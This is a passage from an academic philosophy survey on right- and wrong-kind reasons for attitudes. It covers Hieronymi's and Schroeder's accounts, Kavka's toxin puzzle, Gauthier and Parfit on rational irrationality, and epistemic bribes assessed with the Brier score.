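A demon who exists necessarily is a more serious problem for the test. Suppose that he is evil in every possible world and makes the same threat in every world where you exist. Then there is no possible situation in which you could admire him without the benefit, so the test can't be applied. Lang replies that the test therefore gives us no grounds for calling him good. But he obviously isn't good, and a test that gives no result can't explain why. The test may even give the wrong result, because many logicians treat a conditional as true whenever its "if" clause is impossible, and on that view the threat passes.

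Lang also worries about all these proposals, including his own. Philosophers keep adjusting them to fit the judgement that the mud is worthless, so they seem to use value to identify the right reasons, rather than the other way round. He answers that a buck-passer can separate what value is from how we find out about it. This is a fair answer, since people could recognise water long before they knew what it was made of. But buck-passers who give this answer lose one advantage they hoped for, which was to make it easier to find out what is valuable.

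### Hieronymi's account

Hieronymi (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, thinks the problem begins with defining a reason as something that counts in favour of an action or attitude. The fact that a belief would save your life counts in favour of having it, just as the fact that a lecture will be good counts in favour of attending. Calling the belief unjustified doesn't help, because if your survival counts in favour of the belief, then it justifies the belief in one sense, and we still need to know why this is the wrong sense.

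Hieronymi proposes instead that a reason is a consideration that bears on a question. The account then has four steps.

1. Reasons are items in reasoning, and reasoning aims to settle a question. A fact such as "my office is on the third floor" becomes a reason only in relation to some question, such as whether to take the lift.
2. For some attitudes, there is a question that you settle in having the attitude. If you conclude that the butler did it, you thereby believe that he did it. If you conclude that you will go to the party, you thereby intend to go.
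3. The right kind of reasons for an attitude are those that bear on this question, or that you take to bear on it. Hieronymi calls them *constitutive* reasons.
4. The wrong kind count in favour of the attitude only by showing that it would be good to have. Hieronymi calls them *extrinsic* reasons.

Suppose a mob will kill you unless you testify convincingly that the butler is guilty, and you are a terrible liar. The butler's desire for revenge bears on whether he is guilty, while the threat to your life bears only on whether it would be good to believe he is. You could be completely convinced that it would be good to believe him guilty and still think him innocent. You would then have a belief about the belief that he is guilty, and perhaps an intention to acquire it.

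This differs from the distinction between object-given and state-given reasons, because whether a belief would be good to have can bear on whether it is true. Suppose you are hiring someone to run a propaganda campaign. After one interview, you find you would like to believe that this candidate is the best, and you realise that the candidate made you feel this way. The fact that the belief would be good to have is now evidence that the belief is true, so that fact is a reason of the right kind even though it is about the belief.

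*Ambidextrous Reasons (or Why Reasons First's Reasons Aren't Facts)* gives a simpler example, in which Bill will pay you a large sum to believe that he is rich. The offer is evidence that he is rich, because it suggests that he has money to spare, and it is also an incentive to believe it. If we sort facts into evidence and incentives, this one belongs in both groups. If we count it only as evidence but include its weight as an incentive, a large enough offer could outweigh strong evidence that Bill is poor. It seems better to sort the ways a fact bears on a question, as Hieronymi's account allows.

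As with raising your hand for money, the only question about cooking dinner is whether to do it. If you decide to cook, you have formed an intention, but you still have to carry it out. Some mental activities are similar. You can suppose something because it would help an argument, or imagine something because a friend asked you to.

It is harder to say what question someone settles by having an emotion. Hieronymi suggests that resentment involves several: whether there was a real wrong, what status the wrongdoer has, what status you have, and whether the wrong still matters. You excuse someone by changing your answer to one of the first three, and forgive them by changing your answer to the last. If resentment is making you miserable, that may be a good reason to get rid of the resentment. But your misery doesn't bear on any of these questions, so you couldn't forgive someone for that reason.

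Sharadin (2016), in *Reasons Wrong and Right*, objects that settling questions gives you only judgements. You could judge that Lara is courageous and generous and still not admire her, because admiring someone also involves feeling. Similarly, no number of answers amounts to being afraid. Yet there are plainly right and wrong kinds of reasons for both admiration and fear.

This objection seems correct, but Hieronymi could give up part of the account and keep the rest. People are *answerable* for attitudes like admiration, in that others can ask them for a justification. If you admire Lara, it makes sense to ask you what is admirable about her, and citing a payment would not answer the question. So admiring her may commit you to an answer, even if giving that answer isn't enough to make you admire her. This weaker claim still distinguishes her generosity from the payment.

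The account is less useful to buck-passers. On this account, even a bad reason is of the right kind if you take it to bear on the right question, as with the Capricorn's optimism. So a buck-passer must exclude both bad reasons of the right kind and reasons of the wrong kind. In 2013, Hieronymi doubted that anyone could do this.

### Reasons to wait

In *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons*, Schroeder objects that some facts about the benefits and drawbacks of an attitude seem to be reasons of the right kind. Suppose you are wondering whether to drive to Los Angeles tomorrow. The traffic will be bad, and the trip is worth it only if your brother is there. You think he probably won't be, but he is going to phone this afternoon to tell you. The phone call is a good reason not to decide yet, though it isn't a reason to go or to stay at home. The table lists this case and two others beside similar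 cases involving money.

| | Seems to be the right kind of reason | Seems to be the wrong kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| To have no intention yet | Your brother will soon tell you whether he will be in Los Angeles | You will get $1,000 if you don't decide whether to wear clothes to your talk until half an hour before it |
| To have no belief yet | A laboratory will soon report whether a spot on your skin is harmless | You will get $1,000 if you don't make up your mind about a question on which all the evidence is in |
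| To have an intention now | Your wife needs to know now whether she can have the car tomorrow | You will get $1,000 if you decide now |

The reasons in the middle column have the marks of ordinary reasons. You can easily and rationally put off a decision because your brother is going to phone. It is much harder to stay undecided about wearing clothes to a talk for $1,000, though you could try not to think about the audience. But the facts in the middle column concern what you would gain or lose by making up your mind, and none of them bears on whether to drive or whether the spot is harmless.

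A defender of the distinction between object-given and state-given reasons might say that these are reasons for a separate attitude of withholding judgement, which has its own object. Schroeder answers with the example of someone who has never thought about the trip. This person isn't withholding judgement, but it would still be irrational for them to intend to go while the phone call is yet to come. So the call seems to count directly against the intention.

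Another defence is that the phone call raises the standard your other reasons have to meet before you decide, and isn't itself a reason. Schroeder replies that an offer of $1,000 for remaining undecided doesn't raise the standard. We would then have to explain why some facts raise it and others don't, which is very similar to the original problem.

#### The job an attitude does

Schroeder instead distinguishes between the benefits and drawbacks themselves, according to the role of each attitude. An intention closes deliberation so that we can coordinate our plans and avoid deciding everything when we are busy. If you decide before your brother phones, you may ignore what he tells you. This drawback arises only because the intention serves its usual function, and your wife can plan her day for the same reason. But you would get the $1,000 whether or not the intention served that function.

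On this view, the role of belief is to resolve uncertainty and give us something to rely on when we reason. Waiting for the laboratory's report helps you avoid relying on a mistake. Evidence can also be understood in this way, since it makes you more likely to rely on a truth. The distinction between the right and wrong kinds of reasons would then be a distinction among state-given reasons.

Schroeder offers this as an outline of an answer, and it needs refining. Someone could pay you not to have an intention *that does its usual job*. Whether you got the money would then depend on what the intention did, but the money would still seem to be the wrong kind of reason.

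The proposal could also make it harder to distinguish evidential from practical considerations. Suppose you think the bank will be open on Saturday, but you will lose your house if you wait until then to deposit a cheque and the bank turns out to be closed. That danger may be a reason to hold off believing that the bank will be open, even though it isn't evidence about the bank's hours. It is easy to respond to, and it matters because you would rely on the belief. If Schroeder is right, the practical consequences of being wrong can be the right kind of reason not to believe something, although a bribe can't be.

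#### Getting a decision made

Hieronymi replies that your wife's need for a decision has no bearing on whether to drive, since she doesn't care whether you go or stay. Anyone who accepts the car example therefore has to explain how you can make that decision for the sake of her need.

Hieronymi answers that you make two decisions. The other person's need is a reason to *get the decision made*, which is an action, much like opening a window because the room is stuffy. You then decide whether to drive based on the traffic, the scenery and the chance of seeing your brother. You can make the first decision without making the second, since people sometimes resolve to make up their minds and then fail. The other person's need looks like the right kind of reason for the intention because getting a decision made is usually easy.

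This doesn't yet explain why your wife's need works better than $1,000. In Schroeder's version of these last two cases, there is an 80% chance that your brother will be in Los Angeles, which isn't enough to make the traffic worthwhile. If you had to decide now, you should decide to stay at home. But you also think it 80% likely that he will phone and give you a good reason to go, and it is hard to settle on a plan you expect to abandon. Unlike the money, your wife's need gives you a new reason to stick to your decision, because she will have arranged her day around it, so you no longer expect to change your mind.

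Hieronymi's treatment of the car is convincing, and it shows that these cases need not involve reasons of the right kind for an intention. The first case in the table is less straightforward. Hieronymi says that before your brother phones, you find your information insufficient to decide. But you expect him to confirm that you should stay at home, so you don't expect to change your mind. The skin test is similar, since earlier spots were harmless and this one probably is too. If no report were coming, the same evidence might be enough for you to believe that the spot is harmless. Hieronymi still needs to explain why the prospect of a report makes that evidence insufficient.

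### Standards that come with the attitude

Schroeder's earlier paper applied the distinction beyond mental states, to activities such as tying knots and playing chess. If a millionaire pays you to leave one rope lying on top of another, the payment doesn't make it a correct knot, just as a threat doesn't make a chess move correct. Schroeder thought these cases followed the same pattern as belief and admiration. He suggested that the right kind of reasons are those that everyone engaged in an activity has just because they are engaged in it, whereas the millionaire's offer gives a reason only to you.

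For admiration, Schroeder tried to derive these shared reasons from the fact that we tend to imitate people we admire. If so, everyone who admires anyone has a reason to admire only people who are worth imitating. Sharadin objects that you can admire someone's lifelong campaign to save the rainforests without being moved to imitate it. Schroeder also suggested that everyone has a reason not to represent things falsely. But this would give us only reasons *not* to admire people who lack admirable qualities, so it would not explain why Lara's generosity is a reason to admire her. By 2012, Schroeder was agnostic about the details of his proposal.

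Sharadin starts from the standards of fit for attitudes instead of trying to derive them from shared reasons. A splash of paint might happen to look like a map of the London Underground. You could assess either for accuracy, but the map has to be accurate simply because it is a map of the Underground. Sharadin thinks that belief, fear and admiration likewise have standards of fit simply because of the kinds of attitude they are. A right-kind reason is evidence that an attitude meets its standard. Lara's generosity is evidence that she is admirable, while a payment for admiring her is evidence only that admiring her would be useful.

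This view doesn't require fear or admiration to consist in answering a question. It also predicts that there is no wrong kind of reason for imagining something, because imagining has no standard of this sort. This seems correct. You might imagine that your party has won an election because the fantasy is pleasant or because a billionaire will pay you a million dollars to imagine it, and the payment is no odder a reason than the pleasure.

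The skin test is a counterexample if Schroeder is right about it. The fact that a report is coming isn't evidence about whether the spot is harmless, so it seems to be the wrong kind of reason for holding off belief. Sharadin could follow Hieronymi and treat it as a reason for an action, namely waiting.

The view also depends on what is admirable, and people disagree about this. In the eighteenth century, many people thought that a woman's chastity made her admirable, and so thought it was the right kind of reason to admire her. Some utilitarians think that people are blameworthy when blaming them would do good. If these utilitarians were right, the benefits of blaming someone would be the right kind of reason for blame. Sharadin welcomes this result, because it traces disputes about reasons to disputes about what deserves admiration or blame. But it doesn't help buck-passers, who wanted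 to explain admirability in terms of reasons. Lang makes the same complaint about an earlier proposal by Sven Danielsson and Jonas Olson, who relied on the idea of a "correct" attitude without explaining what makes an attitude correct.

A reason can be of the right kind and still not matter. Lord and Sylvan (2019), in *Reasons*, describe a Boy Scout called Kenny who is tying a half hitch when another scout offers him $20 to tie it wrongly. The handbook's instructions are the right kind of reason for moving the rope in a certain way. But the handbook's standard might not give Kenny any real reason to comply, while the $20 obviously gives him a reason not to. Lord and Sylvan conclude that some right-kind reasons are not normative reasons, because any standard, including the rules for setting a table, produces right-kind reasons.

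### Whether the reward is still a reason

Under most of these proposals, the demon's threat is still a real reason to admire him. Olson, Stratton-Lake and Lang all try to explain why a reason to value something may have nothing to do with how valuable it is. Danielsson and Olson distinguish reasons for *having* an attitude from reasons for its *correctness*, and the threat is a reason only for having it. Sharadin says explicitly that rewards and threats can be strong reasons for belief or admiration.

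Sceptics such as Skorupski and Parfit deny that the demon's threat is a reason to admire him, which would remove the problem for buck-passers. Danielsson and Olson object, and Lang agrees, that if there is a reason to bring it about that you admire the demon, then he has properties that make this appropriate. But a reason to bring about admiration is a reason for an action. The demon may have properties that make the action appropriate without having any that make him worth admiring, so the objection seems to assume what Skorupski denies.

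Hieronymi's position is close to Skorupski's. She holds that a reward for a belief is not "really" a reason for the belief, because you wouldn't believe just by finding the reward convincing. But she doesn't deny that the reward counts in favour of the belief.

Lord and Sylvan think that those who deny that wrong-kind reasons exist overlook how widespread the pattern is. The $20 is plainly a reason for Kenny to move the rope in the wrong way, so we can't explain his case by denying that rewards are reasons. A sceptic can reply that his case is different in kind, because Kenny can easily take the money and tie a bad knot, and he needn't be irrational to do so. Schroeder himself came to regard the knot as a weak argument for this reason. Hieronymi likewise sees no need for a single account of every distinction we might draw between right and wrong kinds of reasons.

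## Rewards for intending: the toxin puzzle and rational irrationality

Rewards for intentions raise a problem that a reward for a belief about the stars does not. An intention normally leads to an action, and you may have good reason to avoid the action. The standard example is from Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but cause no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that you trust completely will check whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you are free to change your mind afterwards.

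### Why the intention is hard to form

This looks like easy money, since there are four ways things could turn out and two of them make you rich.

| | You drink the toxin | You don't drink it |
|---|---|---|
| At midnight you intend to drink | $1 million and a day's illness | $1 million |
| At midnight you don't intend to drink | A day's illness | Nothing changes |

The best outcome is to intend to drink and then not drink, but you can't plan for it. If at midnight you are planning to change your mind in the morning, you don't intend to drink. Intending to drink and then drinking is still a very good bargain, since you get the million for a day's illness. But by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and you will be better off not drinking in either case. You can work this out tonight, which makes it hard to intend to drink.

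1. Tomorrow afternoon, drinking the toxin will make you ill and will make no difference to whether you get the million.
2. So you will have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to.
3. You know this tonight, and you expect to act sensibly tomorrow, so you expect not to drink.
4. You can't intend to do something that you are sure you won't do.
5. So you can't intend tonight to drink the toxin.

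The billionaire's terms forbid the ways round this. You can't sign a contract to give everything you own to your least favourite political party unless you drink, or hire someone to kill you if you don't. Either would give you an ordinary reason to drink. The terms also rule out hypnosis and forgetting the relevant facts. You may grit your teeth and repeat "I will drink that toxin", but this doesn't help, because telling yourself you will drink isn't the same as intending to.

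Kavka's scanner is perfect, so only a real intention to drink the toxin earns the million. If the scanner made mistakes, you could bluff. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, models the offer with a fallible lie detector and cites estimates that real detectors are right 70% to 80% of the time. If a detector catches 80% of liars, someone who falsely claims to intend to drink has a one in five chance of the million, which is worth $200,000 on average, without getting ill.

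Kavka concludes that forming the intention is impossible or extremely difficult. He thinks our reasons for action constrain what we can intend, much as our evidence constrains what we can believe. But he still says the million gives you every reason to intend to drink, even though you have no reason to drink. A sceptic about wrong-kind reasons who accepts Raz's principle would say that the money is a reason only to want the intention, or to bring it about if the terms allowed it.

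#### Ted's curse

It is less clear which part of the argument explains the difficulty. Kavka attributes it to the lack of any reason to drink. But expecting not to drink may be enough to prevent the intention, whatever your reasons are. In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele asks whether someone could properly form an intention to do something they have no reason to do, and then carry it out.

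*So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* (Rudy-Hiller 2019) discusses at length Mele's example of Ted, who is cursed to drink any toxin he comes across and controls only whether he drinks it intentionally. His intentions also last until he finds a good reason to drop them. Ted can win the million because, although he has no reason to drink the toxin, he will drink it anyway, so he won't find a reason to drop the intention tomorrow. Mele concludes that the rest of us fail because we are convinced that we won't even try to drink it.

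Ted's case doesn't quite refute Kavka, who says only that you can't intend to do what you have no reason to do when you also have substantial reasons *not* to do it. Ted will be ill either way, so the illness gives him no reason to avoid drinking intentionally. A better objection is that weak-willed people often intend to do things they think they have no good reason to do. Rudy-Hiller therefore proposes that you can't intend to do something if you believe you will have no *motivating* reason to do it when the time comes. Ted expects to have a motive, because he will still have his intention, but in Kavka's puzzle you don't.

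If Mele or Rudy-Hiller is right, money may be a usable reason to intend. It fails in the toxin puzzle because of what you expect to happen the next day, and it might work where you have no such expectation.

### Reasons to intend that are not reasons to act

James Morauta's *In Defence of State-Based Reasons to Intend* (2010) argues that it does work in such cases. Morauta calls a reason to intend to do something *state-based* if it isn't also a reason to do that thing. This definition is narrower than that of a state-given reason because it applies only to intentions. He considers an argument that there are no state-based reasons.

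1. A fact is a reason for you to intend to do something only if you could intend to do it for that reason.
2. If a fact isn't a reason to do something, you couldn't intend to do it for that reason.
3. So if a fact isn't a reason to do something, it isn't a reason to intend to do it.

Morauta has doubts about the first premise, which applies Raz's principle to intentions. Rose lends money to her friends, and Jill is always getting into financial trouble, so Jill has a reason to be friends with Rose. But if Jill kept up the relationship for that reason, it wouldn't be a friendship.

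His main objection is to the second premise. Suppose a billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, thirty seconds from now, you intend to raise your arm half a minute later. As before, the money will arrive before you act, so it gives you no reason to raise your arm. Morauta is fairly sure that he could form the intention for the sake of the money, perhaps with a little psychological training, and quite sure that somebody could. In a more ordinary example, Claire can't decide whether to see a film tonight or have dinner with friends. The two are equally attractive, and her dithering is keeping her from her work. Deciding to see the film would let her stop thinking about the choice. That isn't a reason to see the film, but Morauta thinks it could be part of her reason for intending to see it.

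*Reasons to Intend* presents the opposing view that it doesn't seem possible to form an intention in response to considerations that bear only on the value of having it. It relies on examples that resemble the toxin puzzle, which Morauta thinks is a bad place to start because it combines a reward for intending with a strong reason not to act. Cases without such a reason not to act are a fairer test of whether the reward itself is the problem.

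Claire's case doesn't settle the matter. She could get back to work just as well by deciding to have dinner with her friends, so she seems to have a reason to make up her mind. Hieronymi would call this a reason to get the decision made, as in the case of the wife who needs to know about the car. Claire could then choose the film for what she likes about it. Morauta replies that if a general incentive to decide can give someone a reason to intend, it is hard to see why other benefits couldn't. But a sceptic will deny that such an incentive gives Claire a reason to intend anything in particular.

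The arm case therefore matters more, since only one of the two possible decisions earns the money. Most people could probably win it. Raising an arm is harmless, so your other reasons leave you free to raise it or not, and the money can settle which you decide to do. Rewards for belief also seemed most effective where the evidence left room for choice, as in Jackson's version of the wager. If raising your arm gave you a painful electric shock, the toxin puzzle would return, because you would know that once the money had arrived you would want to keep your arm down. A sceptic could add that deciding is itself something you do, and that the money is a reason to do it.

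Morauta's verdict on the toxin puzzle depends on who receives the offer. If you can't help believing that you won't drink the toxin, you can't intend to drink it. In that case, if Raz's principle is true, the million isn't a reason for you to intend to. But someone who is unreflective, or confident of always carrying out decisions, may not have that belief. Suppose Emily intends to drink the toxin because of the million, but believes she ought not to drink it. Morauta agrees that she is irrational, but only because her intention conflicts with her judgement about what to do. He finds nothing irrational in intending for the sake of the money. He also thinks she has no reason to drink.

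### Gauthier's case for drinking

David Gauthier thinks you should form the intention and then drink the toxin. His *Assure and Threaten* (1994) begins with a story adapted from David Hume. Your crops will be ready next week and your neighbour's a week later. Each of you would do better with the other's help, but your neighbour will help you only if you sincerely assure them that you will help in return. You are about to sell your farm and retire to Florida, so you will gain nothing by helping once your own harvest is in. If you always do whatever will be best for you from then on, you know you won't help, so you can't sincerely say you will. You therefore have to harvest alone.

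Gauthier concludes that this is a bad way to make decisions. He thinks that a way of deliberating is rational if using it makes your life go best, and that its effects include the actions it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. On his view, when the time comes to carry out an intention, you should compare how well your life will go if you carry it out with how well it would have gone if you had never committed yourself. You should carry it out if doing so leaves you at least as well off. Otherwise the commitment was foolish, and you should do whatever is best for you now.

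Suppose the day's illness is as bad for you as losing $10,000. If you form the intention and drink, you are $990,000 better off than if you had never formed it, so by this test you should drink. Not drinking would leave you another $10,000 better off, but Gauthier thinks this is the wrong comparison. Someone who accepts the test can expect to drink, and can therefore intend to. On this view, the million isn't a state-based reason in Morauta's sense, because your reason to form the intention gives you a reason to carry it out.

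Gauthier supports this by imagining that you could have yourself tied to a couch all night, with a tube in your mouth set to release the toxin in the morning. This would be worth doing for a million dollars if nothing else would convince the billionaire. Making up your mind to drink would get you the same money without the bad night. Gauthier thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

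The couch shows that it can be worth making sure that you will drink, but it works by taking away your choice, and the puzzle is about what to choose when you are free and already have the money. *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* points out that Gauthier needs more than *a* reason to drink, because better reasons not to drink could override it. He needs the earlier plan to outweigh a day of pain that no longer gains you anything. Michael Bratman, whose view Rudy-Hiller mentions, requires that you wouldn't later regret sticking to your plan, but someone lying ill that evening with the money already banked probably would.

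#### Rewards that Gauthier's drinker still misses

Even on Gauthier's view, rational people can't collect every reward for intending. If a threat works, you benefit without having to carry it out. If it fails, carrying it out will normally leave you worse off than if you had never made it. By Gauthier's test, you then shouldn't carry it out, and knowing this, you can't sincerely make it. He accepts that this undermines his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence. He still allows threats that belong to a wider policy, such as a firm's policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices, if the policy as a whole leaves the firm better off. But no such policy could include a threat so disastrous to carry out that the harm would outweigh all the policy's benefits.

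Risk causes a similar problem. Suppose exchanging help with your neighbour has an 80% chance of being worth 8 to you and a 20% chance of being worth nothing, while harvesting alone is worth 5. The expected value of exchanging help is 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, so you would like to make the deal. But if you are unlucky, helping will leave you with nothing, when you would have had 5 without the deal, so you shouldn't help. The only offer you can sincerely make is to help if you are lucky. If your neighbour values returned help at 10, unreturned help at 0 and harvesting alone at 9, this offer is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 to them, so they will turn it down.

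### Making yourself irrational

Derek Parfit accepts that being rational can make you lose a reward, and that it may then be rational to stop being rational for a while. His example in *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984) comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill your children unless you open your safe. Even if you open it, he may kill all of you so that you can't help the police to catch him. You take a drug that makes you very irrational for a short time. You then tell him, in a line that *Rational Irrationality* (2005) quotes, "Go ahead. I love my children. So please kill them." His threats can no longer influence you, and you can't call the police in this state, so he has little to gain by hurting anyone. You might harm your children yourself, but you have no gun, and this risk is much smaller than the one he poses.

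Parfit thinks that it is rational to take the drug but that what you do under its influence is irrational. This is another case of rational irrationality, like the desire to be tortured. He uses it to reject the claim that if it is rational to give yourself a motive, and would be irrational to get rid of it, then acting on it can't be irrational. It would be irrational to bring yourself back to your senses while the robber is in the house, but your behaviour is still very irrational.

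The drug avoids the main obstacle in the toxin puzzle, which is that you can't intend to drink the toxin while planning to change your mind. You can take the drug while planning to be sane again by morning, but Kavka's billionaire forbids this kind of trick.

Gauthier agreed that you should take the drug, but held that your crazy behaviour would also be rational, because it would convince the robber that threats were useless. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, answers by changing the case. The robber now sees you take the drug and knows what it does, so your behaviour makes no difference to him. Under its influence, you burn your manuscripts because you want to preserve them. As Parfit understands Gauthier, an act is rational if it results from a disposition that it is in your interests to have. Burning the manuscripts would then be rational, which Parfit finds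 very hard to believe.

Gauthier had also argued, against David Lewis, that an action can't be irrational if a rational policy requires it. Parfit replies that the policy requires only the disposition, and that the acts are its "unwelcome side-effects". This reply applies directly to the toxin puzzle, because the million depends only on your intending to drink.

Gauthier has a reason for treating actions differently from beliefs. He allows that it can be rational to give yourself an irrational belief, because truth is a standard for beliefs that doesn't depend on how well your life goes. He denies that actions have a similar independent standard, so he thinks choices are rational if they follow from the way of choosing that makes your life go best overall. Parfit replies that irrational actions can be in our interests just as irrational beliefs can, and that a good theory of rationality should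 accept both facts. On this view, a theory can be right even if following it sometimes leaves you worse off.

Parfit's reply is convincing about the drug, but it doesn't refute every version of Gauthier's view. Someone who helps a neighbour as agreed, or drinks the toxin as planned, is carrying out an intention they understand, whereas someone who burns manuscripts in a drugged frenzy is not carrying out any plan. Gauthier could therefore give up the general claim about dispositions and keep the claim about intentions. The toxin would still be a hard case for him, since it is difficult to see what the drinker achieves by sticking to the plan.

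### What an aim does after it has paid

Gauthier and Parfit disagree about whether the acts are rational, but they agree about how to decide whether to acquire a disposition. Parfit explains that the good and bad effects of having a disposition include the effects of the acts it leads to. This matters particularly for aims, because a reward for having an aim may arrive before you act on it, and the aim may go on affecting what you do long after you have spent the money.

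Sometimes a mental state has continuing benefits. In an example from *Reasons and Persons*, Kate's strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed. She thinks it is irrational to do what makes her less happy, so she regards this overwork as irrational. But if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her and she would be worse off overall. She therefore has good reason to keep the desire and put up with the overwork.

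An aim is harder to justify when its benefits are all in the past. Parfit imagines that you share a desert island with someone who tries to enslave you by threatening to set off a bomb. To stay free, you make yourself disposed to ignore threats, and this once saves your life. Then, in a careless moment, your companion threatens to blow you both up unless you hand over a coconut. Rescuers have just landed on the beach, so if you give in you will soon be safe. One version of Gauthier's view implies that you should refuse and die, because without the disposition you would have died earlier. Parfit answers that past benefits are no reason to keep acting on a disposition that has become disastrous, and that you should get rid of it if you can.

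You may be unable to lose the aim before you have an opportunity to act on it, and you should allow for that before you acquire it. Let R be the reward for having the aim, *q* the chance that you will still have it when you can act on it, and C the loss from acting on it. If we ignore other effects, acquiring the aim is worth R − *q* × C. Suppose that someone will pay you $10,000 today for wanting above all else to climb a dangerous mountain. The desire has an even chance of lasting until the climbing season, and the climb would be as bad for you as losing $30,000. The offer is worth $10,000 − ½ × $30,000 = −$5,000, so you should turn it down even though you would certainly get the money.

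You could improve the bargain by arranging for a hypnotist to remove the desire next week, which would reduce *q*. You can have a desire while planning to get rid of it, unlike an intention to drink the toxin. But by next week you will want to climb the mountain more than anything else, so you may skip the appointment.

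## Rewards paid in accuracy: beliefs assessed as choices

An evidentialist can set money, safety and salvation aside as practical benefits that have no bearing on whether a belief is true. This is harder when the reward for a false belief is a larger number of true ones. If belief aims at truth, someone who accepts one false belief in return for ten true ones seems to serve that aim well, even though the ten true beliefs are no evidence for the false one.

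Philosophers call such offers *epistemic bribes*. They are mainly a problem for *epistemic consequentialism*, the view that you should have whichever beliefs would make you most accurate overall. On this view, as on Rinard's equal treatment, beliefs are compared as options, but accuracy is the only benefit that counts.

### The Brier score

To compare options in this way, we need a measure of accuracy. We assign 1 to a true claim and 0 to a false one. The *Brier score* of a credence is the square of its distance from the claim's value, and the score of a set of credences is the average of their scores. Lower scores mean greater accuracy. If your credence in rain is 0.8 and it rains, you score (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. If it stays dry, you score 0.8² = 0.64.

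Suppose the chance of rain is 0.7 and your credence is *c*. Because the Brier score squares the distance between your credence and the truth, your expected score is 0.7 × (1 − *c*)² + 0.3 × *c*², which is lowest, and so best, when *c* is 0.7. If the score were the plain distance, you would do better by rounding up to 1. A measure is *strictly proper* if, like the Brier score, it always gives the best expected score to the credences that match the probabilities. Someone who cares only about their Brier score will therefore normally try to match their credences to the evidence, which makes the score useful for grading weather forecasts and as a training reward for AI systems. This reasoning assumes that your credences don't affect the facts.

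### Emily and the ten children

In a case Hilary Greaves published in 2013, the facts do depend on someone's credence. Emily is walking through the Garden of Epistemic Imps and can plainly see a child playing on the grass. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and each may come out to play in a minute. These ten can read Emily's mind, and the chance that each will come out is 1 − *x*/2, where *x* is her credence that there is a child on the grass. Emily knows all this.

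| | Emily believes her eyes | Emily takes the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that a child is on the grass | 1 | 0 |
| Chance that each of the ten comes out | ½ | 1 |
| Credence that each of the ten comes out | ½ | 1 |
| Squared error about the child on the grass | 0 | 1 |
| Total squared error about the other ten | 10 × ¼ = 2½ | 0 |
| Brier score over the eleven claims | 2½ ÷ 11 = 10/44 | 1/11 |

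If Emily believes her eyes, her credence about each of the other ten children will be half a unit from the truth whatever that child does. Each of these errors adds ¼ to her total squared error, while a complete error about the child on the grass adds only 1. Accepting the bribe would therefore make her more accurate overall whenever there are more than four other children.

Emily can also reduce her expected error by lowering her credence in the child on the grass only part of the way to zero. Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, calculate that if her credence in that child is *x* and her credences in the others match their chances, her expected total error is 1 + 3*x* − 1.5*x*². This rises from *x* = 0 to *x* = 1, so being certain of the child she sees is the least accurate of these options in expectation.

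Only one of the beliefs Emily gets from the bribe goes against her evidence. Once her credence that there is a child on the grass is 0, she has every reason to be certain that the other children will come out. Greaves feels torn about the case. It seems wrong for Emily to deny what is in front of her, but doing so would make her credences more accurate overall.

### Counting every claim

In *Accuracy and the Imps*, Joyce and Weatherson (2019) reply that taking the bribe improves Emily's accuracy only because Greaves scores a selected list of claims. Emily's credences about the eleven children also commit her to credences in every combination of claims about them. One such combination is that there is a child on the grass if and only if the first summerhouse child comes out. If Emily believes her eyes, her credence in this is ½. If she takes the bribe, her credence is 0 and the claim is true.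 But the bribe also makes her certain, correctly, that the first two summerhouse children will both come out, when her credence would otherwise be ¼. To find out whether she gains overall, we have to score all the combinations as well.

There are 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations of children being outside or not. Joyce and Weatherson prove that if Emily's credences obey the laws of probability, scoring these combinations ranks her options in the same order as scoring every claim she could build from the original eleven.

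- *If she believes her eyes*, she gives a credence of 0 to the 1,024 combinations with no child on the grass, and 1/1,024 to each of the others. Her squared errors add up to 1,023 × (1/1,024)² + (1,023/1,024)² = 1,023/1,024.
- *If she takes the bribe*, she is certain of a false combination and gives no credence to the true one. Her squared errors add up to 1 + 1 = 2.

The bribe therefore leaves her a little more than twice as inaccurate. Her average inaccuracy score over all the claims is 0.5, compared with about 0.25 if she believes her eyes, and no credences that obey the laws of probability can do worse. She scores 0.5 because she is now certain of a complete description of the garden that is wrong in one detail. Exactly half the claims have the same truth value under her description as under the true one, so she is right about those and completely wrong about the rest.

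That last fact also makes the measure look rather harsh. Someone certain of a description wrong about all eleven children would also score 0.5, though Emily seems to know much more about the garden. We could avoid this result by giving more weight to simple claims about individual children than to complicated combinations, but then taking the bribe might again improve Emily's score. Joyce and Weatherson would allow only a practical justification for favouring the claims that interest us.

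There is a good argument for assessing more than a short list of beliefs. Ankita is sure that there will be one storm this week, with a 75% chance that it comes on Wednesday and a 25% chance that it comes on Thursday. Bojan forecasts no storm on any day. The storm comes on Thursday. If we score each day separately, Bojan's squared errors add up to 1 and Ankita's to 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125, so Bojan appears to be the better forecaster. But the daily scores leave out Ankita's correct belief that there would be a storm.

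#### Smaller bribes

Joyce and Weatherson's proof covers bribes that take someone from some confidence in the truth to certainty in a completely specific falsehood. They accept that smaller bribes may still improve overall accuracy. Suppose Ankita has credences of 0.9 and 0.5 in two unrelated claims, and knows that these are the chances. If she raises the first credence to 0.91, the second claim's chance will become 1, and she can be certain of it. The change to the first credence adds only 0.0001 to its expected error, while certainty about the second removes an expected error of 0.25. She still gains expected accuracy when combinations of the two claims are scored.

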